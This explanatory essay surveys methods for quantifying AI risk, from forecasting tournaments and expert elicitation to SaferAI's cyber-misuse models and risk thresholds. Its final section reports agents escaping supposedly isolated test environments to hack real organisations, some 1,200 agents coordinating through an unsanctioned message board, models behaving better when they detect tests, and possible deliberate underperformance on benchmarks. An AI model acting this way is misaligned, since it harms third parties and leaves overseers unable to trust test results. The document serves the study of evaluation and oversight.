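The forecasters did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants expected on three well-known benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated progress more than experts did. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports that superforecasters gave the AI outcomes that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%. Superforecasters expected an AI system to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts expected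 it in 2030, but AI systems reached a gold-medal score in July 2025.

Forecasters gave low probabilities to several events that then happened. One unexpectedly fast improvement in language models could have produced all of these misses, so they are closer to a single large surprise than to several independent ones. This makes them weaker evidence of poor calibration than independent misses would be.

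The misses are also weak evidence about who is right on extinction. The institute found no relation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk. Both sides in the 2023 study already expected powerful AI this century, so faster progress affects when it arrives more than whether it causes extinction. Faster progress does count against the assumption that the world changes slowly, which was one of the sceptics' main reasons for giving a low probability.

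The institute now also surveys a standing group of specialists, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. One reader of *Introducing LEAP* doubted that experts are calibrated well enough for their timelines to be very informative. The tournament partly supports this doubt, because its experts also underestimated AI progress. The same reader suggested asking the panel how likely particular harms would be if specific measures were taken against them, which would be more informative to a policymaker than a predicted date.

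### The case against using the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not base decisions on any of these estimates. They accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events. But they object that a government has to justify its decisions to those harmed by them, such as companies that could no longer release open models, and that nobody can justify these particular numbers. They consider three possible justifications for the estimates.

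One way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe is to count similar cases. Forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, though they admit that the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree.

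Forecasters can use a tested theory to estimate the risk of an event that has no past record. Nobody has seen an asteroid cause a global catastrophe, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size increases, so they can extrapolate to large ones. For AI, some forecasters assume that a machine as capable as a person would need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if that is correct, it doesn't give the probability that people would lose control of such a machine.

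That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". People sometimes trust the judgment of forecasters who have been right before. But Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock themselves warned before the tournament, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), that feedback on accuracy is slow in this field and that good short-term proxies are hard to find.

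Narayanan and Kapoor add that a forecaster can have a better record than her peers on everyday questions and still exaggerate every rare danger, because ordinary scoring barely penalizes the error. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose forecaster A puts a risk at 1% and forecaster B puts it at one in a million. If the event doesn't happen, A's score is only about 0.0001 worse than B's. On an everyday question, a forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts to distinguish a perfect forecaster from one who is perfect except that she never goes below 1%.

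The number is so large because the score mixes rare events with everyday ones. Someone who looked only at the events A rated at 1% could catch a large exaggeration much sooner. By the rule in RAND's study of driverless cars, if none of about 300 such events occurred, that would be enough to reject a true rate of 1%. But the result would apply to AI extinction only if those events resembled it closely enough, and no such reference class is available.

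They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who fear AI are more likely to enter the field, and the *logarithmic score*, another common scoring rule, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who rules out an event that then happens, which they think encourages an unsure forecaster to report the higher end of her range. The second argument is weak because, as they concede in a note, the best report under such a rule is the mean of the range, which is also what a decision needs. If a forecaster finds risks of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 equally plausible, the middle value is 0.1% but the mean is 0.37%. Wider error bars raised the estimated probability of a reactor accident in the same way.

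### Acting without a number

The usual reply is that refusing to state a probability doesn't avoid the need for one. A researcher commenting on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus proposed starting from the decision and asking how high the risk would have to be to change it. Suppose a safety rule costs €20 billion and would cut the probability of a catastrophe costing €20 trillion by a tenth. If *p* is the probability without the rule, the rule pays for itself when

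$$0.1 \times p \times 20{,}000 > 20, \quad\text{or}\quad p > 1\%$$

A government that cares about expected cost and rejects the rule is acting as if *p* were below 1%, even if nobody in it has named a figure. The tournament medians for catastrophe, 2.13% and 12%, are both above that threshold, so the government wouldn't have to decide which group to believe. If the rule cost €100 billion, the threshold would be 5% and the disagreement would matter. One sceptic in the 2023 study similarly argued that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity calls for the same policy as a 25% chance, because both are far too high.

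The reply is limited because a decision shows only which side of a threshold someone is on. A person who follows Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case rule may act in one decision as if the risk were at the top of her range and in another as if it were at the bottom, so no single number describes her. The calculation also assumes that the safety policy would cut the risk by a tenth. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make AI controllable simply because customers want products that work. This makes it hard to estimate what the risk would be without a safety policy, and even harder to estimate how much a policy would change it.

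Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the arithmetic and still object that a government may not impose €20 billion of costs based on a probability it cannot defend. But people who would die in a catastrophe can also ask the government to justify doing nothing. Putting the burden of proof on those who want restrictions is a political choice, and not knowing the probability doesn't settle it. Another reader noticed that Narayanan and Kapoor are themselves confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. If the evidence is too poor to support a forecast of 10%, it is hard to see how it supports that claim. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked why a policy shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

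In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman argues that probabilities for rare events can be useful to policymakers. She works for the forecasting platform Metaculus, as she discloses, and was one of the researchers on the 2023 study. She says explicit probabilities let people check later who was right about AI progress, and that they complement scenario planning. This is convincing for forecasts of progress, which Narayanan and Kapoor also support, but for forecasts of extinction the check would come too late.

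A compromise is to report how much the evidence leaves open. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a die with a star on one side and three other sides that might also have one. The *belief* that a star will come up is 1/6, which counts only the side known to have a star. The *plausibility* is 4/6, which counts every side that could. Together, the two figures form an imprecise probability, which shows how much of the uncertainty comes from ignorance. For AI catastrophe, the range would be very wide. If it ran from 0.1% to 25%, it would contain both the 1% and 5% thresholds, so a government would still need a way to choose within it. One way to narrow the range is to break the catastrophe into steps and estimate each separately, as builders of numerical risk models do.

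## Numerical models of AI risk, 2025 to 2026

Nobody can predict with much confidence how much damage criminals will do with AI next year. But a security specialist may know how often ransomware gangs get into a company's network, and an insurer may know what the victims pay. Analysts can split the estimate into parts like these and ask each expert about the part they know. Reactor engineers did this with event trees and fault trees in the 1970s, and several groups of researchers adapted the approach to AI in 2025.

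### What assessors have to write down

*Probabilistic risk assessment* is the name for calculations like those in the *Reactor Safety Study*. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask assessors to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, and to document the evidence, assumptions and reasoning behind each estimate. Assessors give their estimates as broad bands, such as powers of ten, because no record of past failures would support a precise figure. For every important step through which harm could spread, they must state their method and the evidence for it, or say that there is none. A workbook then combines their entries into a report card. In Aven's terms, the bands are the measure of uncertainty, Q, and the notes are the background knowledge, K.

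Assessors identify risks by considering the AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of dangerous subjects, its tools and access, and the parts of life it could affect. They imagine each of these in turn at the highest level plausible for that system, leave the others unchanged, and ask what harm becomes possible. For example, an assessor might imagine that the invoice agent could also open the company's payroll.

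She also asks what harm the agent could do by being good at its task. An agent does harm through incompetence if it misreads a scanned invoice, and through competence if it learns to split large payments to stay below an approval limit. Wisakanto and colleagues expect harm through competence to be larger and harder to predict, because testers can't find it just by checking whether the agent fails to do what its designers specified.

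Wisakanto and colleagues accept that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. They choose to cover many risks roughly, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This makes their estimates imprecise. According to *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), Wisakanto and colleagues suggest multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it exists, and that harm follows if someone does. If an assessor puts each probability between 1% and 10%, for example, the product could be anywhere between one in a million and one in 1,000.

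### Six steps to a number

Murray and colleagues work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risks. Their method covers fewer scenarios in more detail. The table shows the method's six steps applied to fraud against the company with the invoice agent.

| Step | What the analysts do | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Choose scenarios | Combine types of attacker, target and method, and keep the most relevant | Fraudsters send forged invoices |
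| 2. Split each scenario into factors | Separate the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage | 10 fraudsters make 5 attempts each per year |
| 3. Estimate a baseline | Use past records to estimate each factor without AI | Losses before fraudsters used AI |
| 4. Choose an indicator | Find a test of AI that is relevant to each factor | A test of writing convincing business documents |
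| 5. Estimate the effect of AI | Ask experts what each factor would be if an AI system could pass the test | Would more of the forgeries succeed? |
| 6. Combine the estimates | Run a simulation that carries the experts' uncertainty into the total | A range for the yearly loss |

The expected yearly harm from a scenario is the product of four factors:

$$\text{expected yearly harm} = N \times A \times P \times D$$

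The expected harm per year is N × A × P × D, where N is the number of attackers, A is the number of attempts each makes in a year, P is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and D is the damage from each success. With ten fraudsters, five attempts each, a 0.4% chance of success and €20,000 in damage per success, the expected harm is €4,000 a year. If AI doubled the number of fraudsters and quadrupled their chance of success, the expected harm would rise to €32,000 a year. Murray and colleagues call the increase over the baseline, here €28,000, *uplift*.

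Analysts also have to decide how finely to divide P into steps. Narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a test, but a list of them leaves out some routes that an expert would have allowed for if asked a broader question. Experts may also imagine different routes when they estimate the same step, so their combined figure may not describe any possible attack.

### How ranges multiply

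Suppose Ruth and Clara each give a range for the three steps that must succeed before a forged invoice costs the company money. Each estimate assumes that the previous step has succeeded.

| Step | Ruth | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice reaches the agent | 10% to 40% | 20% to 80% |
| The agent pays it | 5% to 20% | 10% to 40% |
| The bank can't recover the money | 10% to 40% | 20% to 80% |
| All three | 0.05% to 3.2% | 0.4% to 25.6% |

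The highest figure either woman gives is eight times the lowest for any single step and 512 times the lowest for the whole chain. With 50 attempts a year at €20,000 each, the expected annual loss could range from €500 to €256,000.

These extremes are unlikely, because they require all three steps to be at the same end of their ranges. *Monte Carlo simulation* takes this into account. A computer draws a random value for each step, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If each step's value follows a log-normal distribution and has a 90% chance of being within its range, about 90% of Ruth's totals fall between 0.12% and 1.3%. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, compared with 64 times when she multiplies the ends of her ranges.

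The narrower range is right only if Ruth's errors are independent. If she has underestimated fraudsters in general, all three of her figures may be too low. Reactor analysts faced the same problem when one earthquake could disable several safety systems.

To combine Clara's and Ruth's estimates, Murray and colleagues pick one of the two experts at random for each run of the simulation and use only her estimates. Here that gives a 90% range of about 0.16% to 8.2%. Picking an expert separately for each step would narrow the range to 0.24% to 5.4%, because Clara's high estimates would often be paired with Ruth's low ones. Using one expert per run preserves the fact that Clara is more worried than Ruth about every step.

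The average over all the runs is about 2.3%, and Clara's runs account for eight-ninths of it. A manager who decides by expected loss would therefore rely mostly on Clara, although the simulation gives both women equal weight.

### Nine kinds of cyberattack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. They range from an amateur tricking a company into paying a genuine invoice into the wrong account to a state's hackers stealing secrets from a government or a defence company. The others include data theft, ransomware attacks on small and large companies, and sabotage of electricity networks. The researchers measured all harm in dollars.

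To calculate the chance that an attack succeeds, they divided it into steps taken from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods. The catalogue has 14 categories, such as getting into a network and moving between its computers, and each scenario uses those it needs. An attack succeeds only if every step does, so with *s₁* to *sₙ* for success at each step,

$$P = P(s_1) \times P(s_2 \mid s_1) \times \dots \times P(s_n \mid s_{n-1})$$

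Some steps can succeed in more than one way. If a stolen password works 20% of the time, a software flaw works 30% of the time, and the two are independent, an attacker who can try both gets in with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. Analysts often add a term for unlisted routes, which serves the same purpose as Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category. Murray and colleagues set this term to zero to keep their method simple, so they may underestimate the probability that a step with several possible routes succeeds.

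The baseline figures came from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, mostly from the previous two or three years. These sources are incomplete because criminals don't disclose failed attempts and many victims don't report crimes. A specialist reviewed each baseline, but a reviewer who sees a finished estimate may stay too close to it. To test this, the researchers gave one reviewer 12 probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting arguments. He objected to all three. This result is encouraging, although the test involved only one reviewer and large errors are easier to spot than small ones.

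### From a test score to a probability

Researchers have no data linking an AI system's test scores to the success of real attacks, so Murray and colleagues asked experts to estimate the relationship. They used two *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing AI systems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses 40 real security flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For each factor, the researchers picked the more relevant benchmark and chose five of its tasks, from easy to hard. They then asked each expert to estimate the factor, assuming attackers had an AI system that could solve a given task and all easier ones but usually failed at harder ones.

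An expert might estimate that a ransomware gang gets into a small company's network 20% of the time without AI, 25% with a system that can solve an easy task, and 40% with one that can solve the hardest. With these estimates, anyone can test a new AI system, find the hardest task it solves, and look up the probability. But that probability is still the expert's judgment, even though it is looked up using an exact test score.

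The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts used a version of the *Delphi method*, in which they make estimates alone, discuss them, and then revise them privately. For each question they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. The study covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, and even that required 50 such estimates from each expert. One expert apparently ignored the baseline and gave a figure a third of its size, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI.

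The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave wider ranges. Some did and others did not, with correlations from 0.08 to 0.8. A low correlation may mean that an expert is overconfident, or that she knows something the others don't and has good reason to be confident in an unusual estimate. The researchers acknowledge that their check assumes the experts have equal access to information.

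Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, replaced the experts for the other eight scenarios. The researchers asked it to answer as five different specialists, such as someone companies hire to attack their own systems. On the ransomware scenario, its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of damage and of the number of attackers and attempts were up to 70% lower. The experts predicted a much larger increase in total risk than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

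Estimates from the five simulated specialists varied less than those from the human experts. This agreement is weak evidence that the estimates were accurate, because the same model produced them all. Human specialists can correct one another because they have different background information, whereas the simulated ones differ mainly in their instructions. A second round of estimates did not noticeably improve the results.

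### What the study found

The results compare three levels of AI: the baseline; the best systems of October 2025, which could solve about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench; and a system that could solve every task in both. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected harm above the baseline, and a system that could solve every task raised it further. The largest increase at the 2025 level was in phishing by amateurs. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from more attackers, and in others from attacks that were more likely to succeed or did more damage. More attempts per attacker was never the main cause.

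The phishing estimate is the least connected to the benchmarks because the attack depends on deceiving people, which neither Cybench nor BountyBench measures. The estimate therefore depends mainly on assumptions about AI-written emails already built into the language model.

In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. The language model's explanation was that AI tools might mislead or slow skilled attackers. But part of the reduction came from the model's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. This can lower the calculated harm even if the best guess rises. For example, if the baseline treats losses of €10,000, €20,000 and €120,000 as equally likely, the average is €50,000. An estimator who thinks AI makes attacks more damaging might raise the middle figure to €25,000 but give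 a range of only €20,000 to €30,000, which lowers the average to €25,000.

The researchers also assumed that attackers could get around an AI company's safeguards, and they did not model how defenders would respond to the new attacks. Both choices tend to raise the estimates, while the language model's cautious figures for damage and the number of attackers tend to lower them. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions and describe them as a starting point for criticism.

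### More capable AI, wider uncertainty

In almost every scenario, the range of plausible figures for yearly harm widened as the assumed capability of the AI increased. Part of this widening would happen even if the estimators were equally sure at every capability level. For example, if all the estimates are ten times as large, a range of $1 million to $3 million becomes $10 million to $30 million, although the highest figure is still three times the lowest.

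The ransomware scenario provides better evidence because the researchers rescaled its results to remove differences in size. The human experts' estimates still gave more weight to extreme outcomes as capability rose. The experts had some experience of criminals using present-day AI but none of criminals using a system that could solve every task, so their background information was weakest for the systems a regulator would most want to know about before release. The language model's estimates, by contrast, were about equally uncertain at all three levels and least uncertain for the AI of 2025. Analysts who relied on the model alone could miss the growth in uncertainty.

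The simulation measures uncertainty about the average harm per year, not about the harm in a particular year. Suppose an attack on the electricity network has a 1% chance of happening each year and would cost $10 billion. An analyst could be certain that the average harm is $100 million a year, yet the harm in any given year would be either zero or $10 billion. The method can therefore support the statement "we are 90% confident that the average yearly harm exceeds $100 million", but supporting "there is a 90% chance that next year's harm will exceed $100 million" would require another simulation that includes chance variation. In Kaplan and Garrick's terms, each run produces only the average of a risk curve. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling rare, extreme losses separately.

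### Writing the scenarios first

The SaferAI researchers mostly chose attacks that resemble past ones. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned about harms that nobody has imagined. They propose that one group write detailed stories of AI catastrophes and that a separate group of *underwriters*, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely and how costly each would be. The groups would repeat this regularly, each learning from the other's work.

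American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For a 2024 government survey, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium from a named street corner in Atlanta. The scenario specified the amount of explosive and the wind direction. An insurer that knows which buildings and workers it covers downwind can estimate the cost, although no such attack has happened.

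Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing a new scenario moves it into the second group, where an underwriter can estimate it. They start from a standard insurance formula for the total loss up to time *t*:

$$X(t) = \sum_{i=1}^{N(t)} Z_i$$

N(t) is the number of events by time t, and Zᵢ is the loss from event i. Suppose AI accidents of a known type happen once every five years and cost €50 million each, for an expected loss of €10 million a year. A writer then imagines a failure that has not happened yet, which an underwriter expects once in 20 years at a cost of €400 million. This adds €20 million a year, so an insurer that counted only past events would have estimated a third of the total expected loss.

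A detailed story makes it easier to estimate the damage but harder to estimate the probability. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner in that exact wind is almost zero, so the underwriter has to decide which wider group of attacks the story represents, which is the reference class problem again. Detail can also make a story more convincing even though every added detail makes it less probable, which is a good reason to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, as Carpenter and colleagues recommend. They argue that the process could reduce exaggerated fears as well as complacency, because the writers have to turn a vague worry into a specific chain of events before the underwriters can price it.

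The process can't solve the completeness problem. If each round of writing produces important new scenarios, the list is incomplete, but a round that produces none may mean only that the writers have run out of ideas. Underwriters also know far more about property damage in Atlanta than about the effects of an AI system that doesn't exist yet. The proposal does more than SaferAI's method to find unfamiliar risks but, unlike that method, doesn't link their probabilities to measurements of what AI can do.

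### Numerical limits on risk

Such estimates can be compared with a *risk threshold*, a limit on acceptable risk. Aviation has had one for decades. American regulators require that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Confirming this in flight would take about three billion hours without such a failure, by the rule in RAND's study of driverless cars, so engineers instead calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts.

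This is harder for AI because, as Wisakanto and colleagues point out, nobody can divide a modern AI system into components with known failure rates. In its scenarios, SaferAI instead divides the attack into steps, and the numbers for those steps come mainly from judgment.

In their methods paper, Murray and colleagues outline how a limit could work. Suppose a regulator allows AI to add at most $10 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime, and analysts think one scenario accounts for 5% of the total. The limit for that scenario would be $500 million. If the estimated addition is $800 million, the AI company's safeguards have to reduce it by at least 37.5%, and someone has to test whether they do.

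The regulator also has to decide which part of the range to use. If $800 million is the average but the analysts are only 90% confident that the figure is below $2 billion, a cautious regulator would require a reduction of three-quarters. The 5% share is also uncertain. The cyber researchers had to define their scenarios narrowly to estimate them, so they can't say how much of all cybercrime the nine scenarios cover.

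In 2025, the safety frameworks of companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for capabilities rather than for risk. If tests showed that an AI system had a specified dangerous ability, the company would apply specified safeguards. A company can test for an ability before release, whereas estimating harm requires many more assumptions. But two systems with the same ability can carry very different risks if one has strong safeguards and anyone can download and modify the other. A company also can't use a capability threshold to determine how much a safeguard reduces harm, or whether the reduction is enough. Wisakanto and colleagues add that vague thresholds leave room for loose interpretation, especially when companies evaluate themselves.

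Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. They found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and finance, combine probability estimates with fixed requirements for unacceptable events. The same combination seems wise for AI, because when estimates are as uncertain as those in the cyber study, a company could meet a purely numerical limit by changing a few assumptions.

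### What the numbers reveal and what they hide

The researchers largely accept the objection that the results of all these models are only as good as their assumptions. Murray and colleagues reply that specific numbers, unlike a statement such as "AI significantly increases the risk," let experts see exactly where they disagree.

The cyber study partly supports this claim. The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers and amounts of damage than about probabilities, so researchers now know where better data would help most. In the example, Ruth and Clara's totals differ by a factor of eight because, as the table shows, their estimates differ by a factor of two on each of three steps. The company could settle their disagreement about the first step by sending test forgeries and counting how many reach the agent.

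A numerical model can also be visibly wrong. If it predicts ten times as much damage and the damage hardly changes, its developers have to explain why. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI can solve all of BountyBench, gangs will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock a company's data. Companies that monitor cybercrime should be able to see such a rise, but explaining it would be harder because AI, criminals and defences all change at once. The researchers therefore want to publish predictions before running experiments that compare attackers with and without AI.

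Finding a disagreement doesn't settle it, as Ruth and Clara's argument over other suppliers' agents showed. More seriously, comparing estimates can't reveal an assumption that everyone shares. All nine experts estimated what attackers could do with full access to an AI system, so their disagreements don't show whether the company's safeguards would work. If they all overlooked the same kind of attack, their ranges might overlap and still miss the true figure. Readers can find such an assumption only if the researchers wrote it down, which is the strongest argument for the documentation that Wisakanto and colleagues require.

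Every scenario relies on benchmark scores to measure what an AI system can do. But testers may fail to bring out all of a system's abilities, or the system may deliberately do badly on a test. Murray and colleagues warn that either would make the estimates too low in every scenario. They think the probability of this could matter more than any other number in the models, but they have not yet included it.

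## AI agents and the assumptions behind their safety tests, 2025 to 2026

An AI agent's test score supports a claim about risk only when combined with assumptions. Developers assume that the test environment is closed off from the outside world, that the agent behaves the same way when it detects a test, and that the test tasks are a fair sample of those it will meet in use. Ruth wrote down one such assumption, that live invoices would be like the test invoices. Developers often leave such assumptions unstated because they seem too obvious to mention. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents had reached real companies' systems from test environments that were supposed to be closed.

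### Tests that reached the real world

To measure how well a model can attack computers, a company may give it a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which the model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and find a hidden piece of information. Testers switch off the usual safeguards to see what the model can do without them. This is safe as long as everything the model can reach is fictional, and an assessor who assumes this will estimate the probability of harm to a real company as close to zero.

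Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three exercises run on the false assumption that the models had no internet access. The prompt told the models the same. Anthropic and Irregular, its partner in running the tests, had misunderstood each other, and neither noticed. Anthropic later reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, and harmful software from one run ended up on 15 real computers.

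Six in 141,006 is about one run in 23,500, but that rate is a poor guide to future tests. Four of the six runs came from a single exercise, whose fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. A different name might have prevented all four. Anthropic doesn't report how many times it ran that exercise, so outsiders can't calculate its rate.

The models might have noticed the mistake, just as a self-driving car's sensors may detect something its assessors don't know. But the prompt gave the models the testers' false assumption, so models and testers had the same error in their background information, K. Suppose an agent starts with a 0.1% probability that its target is real, because its instructions say otherwise, and then finds evidence that is 100 times as likely if the target is real. By Bayes' theorem, the probability rises to about 9%. An agent that acts on the more likely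 hypothesis will continue the attack, although few people would accept a 9% chance of attacking a real company.

Claude Mythos 5, the model that put the harmful software online, wrote in its reasoning that this would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real, but this never led it to stop, so better information would not have been enough. An internal research model did stop when it concluded that the system was real. Anthropic considers this consistent with newer models responding better, but cautions that the incidents were not a controlled comparison.

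OpenAI (2026) instead assumed that its models could not escape the test environment, which it called a "highly isolated environment" and which had no direct internet access. The models escaped and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test's safety depended on a limit to the models' hacking ability, which testers can't safely assume when that ability is what they are trying to measure.

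OpenAI also meant to keep the agents apart from one another. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them had been communicating through an unsanctioned message board. This undermines the statistics as well as the security, because calculations such as RAND's for driverless cars treat trials as independent. If the results of any two runs have a correlation of ρ, then *n* runs are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

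independent runs for estimating an average. With a correlation of just 0.1, 1,200 runs are worth about ten.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, and staff traced it to the message board. The staff on call decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop. Somebody at OpenAI therefore had evidence that the isolation was failing, so a risk statement that refers to "what the company knew" has to specify which people it means.

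### Models that recognise a test

In Anthropic's incidents, models mistook the real world for a test. Testers also worry that a model may recognise a test and behave better because of it. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define the resulting gap as

$$ED = P_T - P_D$$

Here P_T is how often a behaviour occurs under test conditions, and P_D is how often it occurs in conditions like real use. In the paper's example, the limit is 10% and a model *schemes*, meaning it secretly works against its developers, in 5% of test runs, so it passes the test. If other evidence suggests that test conditions lower the rate by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25%, which is above the limit.

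Averaging over more runs doesn't reveal a difference between how a model behaves in tests and in real use. Suppose half of the runs look like tests and half look like real use. A model that schemes in 5% of the first half and 25% of the second averages 15%, the same as a model that schemes in 15% of both. Vishwarupe and colleagues use a similar pair of models to prove the general point. Testers therefore have to compare the two conditions directly, using both realistic tasks and obvious tests.

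The possibility that a model recognises a test weakens some conclusions more than others. A model that writes working attack software during a test has shown that it can, whether or not it recognised the test. A claim that a model rarely does something harmful is much less reliable, because the model could suppress the behaviour whenever it detects a test.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well models detect tests. They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked each up to five questions about whether a transcript came from a test. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families scored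 highest in its family.

These scores depend partly on method. Which model wrote the real-use transcripts accounted for 11% of the variation in the ratings, because every model rated transcripts from Claude models as the most like real use. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked badly for another. Li and colleagues corrected for both problems. However, they measured only what a model can do when asked to look for a test, and an agent working on a task may never consider whether it is being tested.

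Detection at this level could make a test understate how often an agent misbehaves. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of tests and mistakes 20% of real tasks for tests, which gives it a detection score of 0.80, within the range that Li and colleagues found. If it misbehaves a quarter of the time when it detects no test, and never when it detects one, it would misbehave in 5% of tests and 20% of real tasks.

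| Share of tests the agent recognises | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 20% |
| 80% | 5% | 20% |
| 98% | 0.5% | 20% |

Better detection of tests makes the agent look safer without making it safer. At 80% detection, the true rate of misbehavior is four times the measured rate, and at 98% it is 40 times. The gap could be even larger for an agent that misbehaved only when it was nearly certain of being in real use.

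Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation increased covert behaviour, and adding reasoning about tests reduced it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing models' awareness shifted their behaviour by different amounts and in different directions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that reasoning models behave much the same when they say they are in a test. It also reports that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A high score for detecting tests therefore shows that a model's behaviour could differ between tests and real use, but not by how much.

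Testers often look for awareness by checking whether a model mentions being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a language model called Beam does so in safety tests and in ordinary use. The rates were similar, except in a test of prompts designed to get round its safeguards. The report warns that silence is not evidence that a model is unaware of being tested, though strictly speaking it is weak evidence. If a model recognises half of its tests and mentions a third of those it recognises, silence lowers the probability that it recognised a particular test from 50% to 40%.

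Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple statistical tools could use this activity to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied. Vishwarupe and colleagues report internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in one coding test, 16% of a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a test in about 9% of transcripts in an alignment evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that models recognise far more tests than they mention, but the figures come from different tests, so they don't show how large the difference is.

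More realistic tests would help only up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that many dangers arise only in high-stakes tasks for which companies probably don't yet use AI models. A model that receives such a task has good reason to suspect a test, even if the details are realistic. According to *A Calibrated Instrument*, one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise that it was being evaluated.

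### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Even if a model never recognises that it is being tested, developers can try only a tiny fraction of the requests it will receive. By the rule in RAND's study, 1,000 tests without a failure indicate a failure rate of at most about 0.3%, which could still mean hundreds of failures in 100,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each test by measuring how close the model came to failing.

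A language model chooses its words at random from probabilities it calculates, so it may refuse a dangerous request a thousand times and then answer it. Jones and colleagues call the probability that a request produces the unwanted behaviour its *elicitation probability*. When that behaviour is one specific answer, they can calculate this directly from the model's word probabilities, even if it is one in 100 million and nobody ever sees the model give that answer. When the behaviour can take many forms, they have to sample repeatedly, which takes much more computation.

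Most of the danger usually comes from the few requests with the highest elicitation probabilities. The method estimates how high these will go in a larger set. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

and takes the ten highest scores in the test. For each, it works out the fraction of requests that score at least as high, 1/*n*, and fits a straight line:

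$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\psi + b$$

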